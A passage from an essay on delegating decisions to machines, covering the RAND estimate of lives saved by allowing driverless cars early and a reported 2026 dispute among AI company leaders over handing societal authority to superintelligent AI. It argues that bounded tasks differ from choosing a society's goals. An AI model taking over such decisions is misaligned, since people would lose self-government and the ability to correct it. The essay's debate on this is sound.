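Keeping experts in charge until every doubt is settled also harms people. Kalra and Groves estimated the harm in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study of American roads, by comparing allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They assumed that the cars would spread gradually and keep improving after their introduction, and varied the speed of both across hundreds of scenarios.

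Over about 15 years, early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over about 30 years, it saved more lives in every scenario, and in many the difference was more than half a million.

For example, suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Driverless cars start out 10% safer and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer in the ninth year. Once allowed, they take over another 10% of all driving each year. If the government allows them at once, they prevent 400 deaths in the first year, 1,600 in the second and 114,000 over nine years. If it waits until they are 90% safer, they prevent only 3,600 over the same period, all in the ninth year, when they do a tenth of the driving.

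Driverless cars would save few lives directly in the early years, but those years give them time to spread. Starting small also limits the damage from a mistake. If the first cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause 400 extra deaths in the first year, and the government could withdraw them. The estimate would change more if an early disaster turned the public against driverless cars for a decade, or if human-driven cars became much safer in the meantime.

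Regulators could not realistically wait for proof that a fleet reduces deaths by 10%. By the earlier calculation for fatal crashes, a fleet that was truly 10% safer would have to drive about 55 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers. That is roughly 200 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Regulators who want to introduce slightly safer cars therefore have to rely on data about more common harms, such as injuries, and accept some doubt about deaths.

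The model is better evidence for allowing the cars onto the roads than for banning human drivers, because a ban would take effect everywhere at once and be harder to reverse. Hospitals can also make the change gradually, by handing over one kind of scan at a time and stopping if the results are bad.

### Bounded tasks and the authority to set goals

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how far people should take this reasoning. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the article, supporters of this view cite driverless cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer, people should drive much less, if at all. It also reports that Anthropic's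 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at rival companies objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His colleague Dean Ball had criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him saying that people share this view because they think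 the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

On the day the Axios article appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios, which stood by its report, had confused governing society with completing a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as his examples of tasks. He thought giving AI more independence in such tasks was desirable in many cases, but that some uses might need to be slowed or stopped. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

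Some critics were not persuaded by Amodei's denial. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' statements. Anthropic says that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose letting AI govern society, so their stated positions are closer than the argument makes them seem.

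Amodei's distinction is sound whether or not his critics are right about his views. People already agree that driving should cause fewer injuries, outsiders can count those injuries, and a city can withdraw a company's permit. None of this holds for choosing a society's goals. People have not agreed on a measure by which a machine could do better than voters, and a system that chose society's goals would also set the standard for judging its own success. The premise about good outcomes fails too, because one purpose of democratic decisions is to let people govern themselves, even when they choose badly.

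It can be hard to separate a bounded task from a decision about values. Software that drives a car is performing a task, but whoever sets its penalties for stopping needlessly or killing a pedestrian is deciding how to distribute risk. Allocating hospital beds also requires a decision about whose lives to put first, though it may seem like a bounded job. The people affected, or institutions answerable to them, should make those choices, even when a machine applies them to every case. Mills reports that in a 2024 essay Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Even if the systems derived their judgements from human values, as he suggested they might, that would go well beyond a bounded task.

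Authority can also pass to machines through many small, reasonable replacements. Millar and Kerr write that the logic of delegation has "a calm banality about it". A court might replace its bail judges because the algorithm is better, then stop training people to assess defendants, and eventually have nobody who can tell whether the algorithm's objectives are still right. When the pandemic began, the city in the bail study could fall back on its judges. A city that had replaced its judges ten years earlier would have had to keep using the algorithm or find people who still knew how to do the job.
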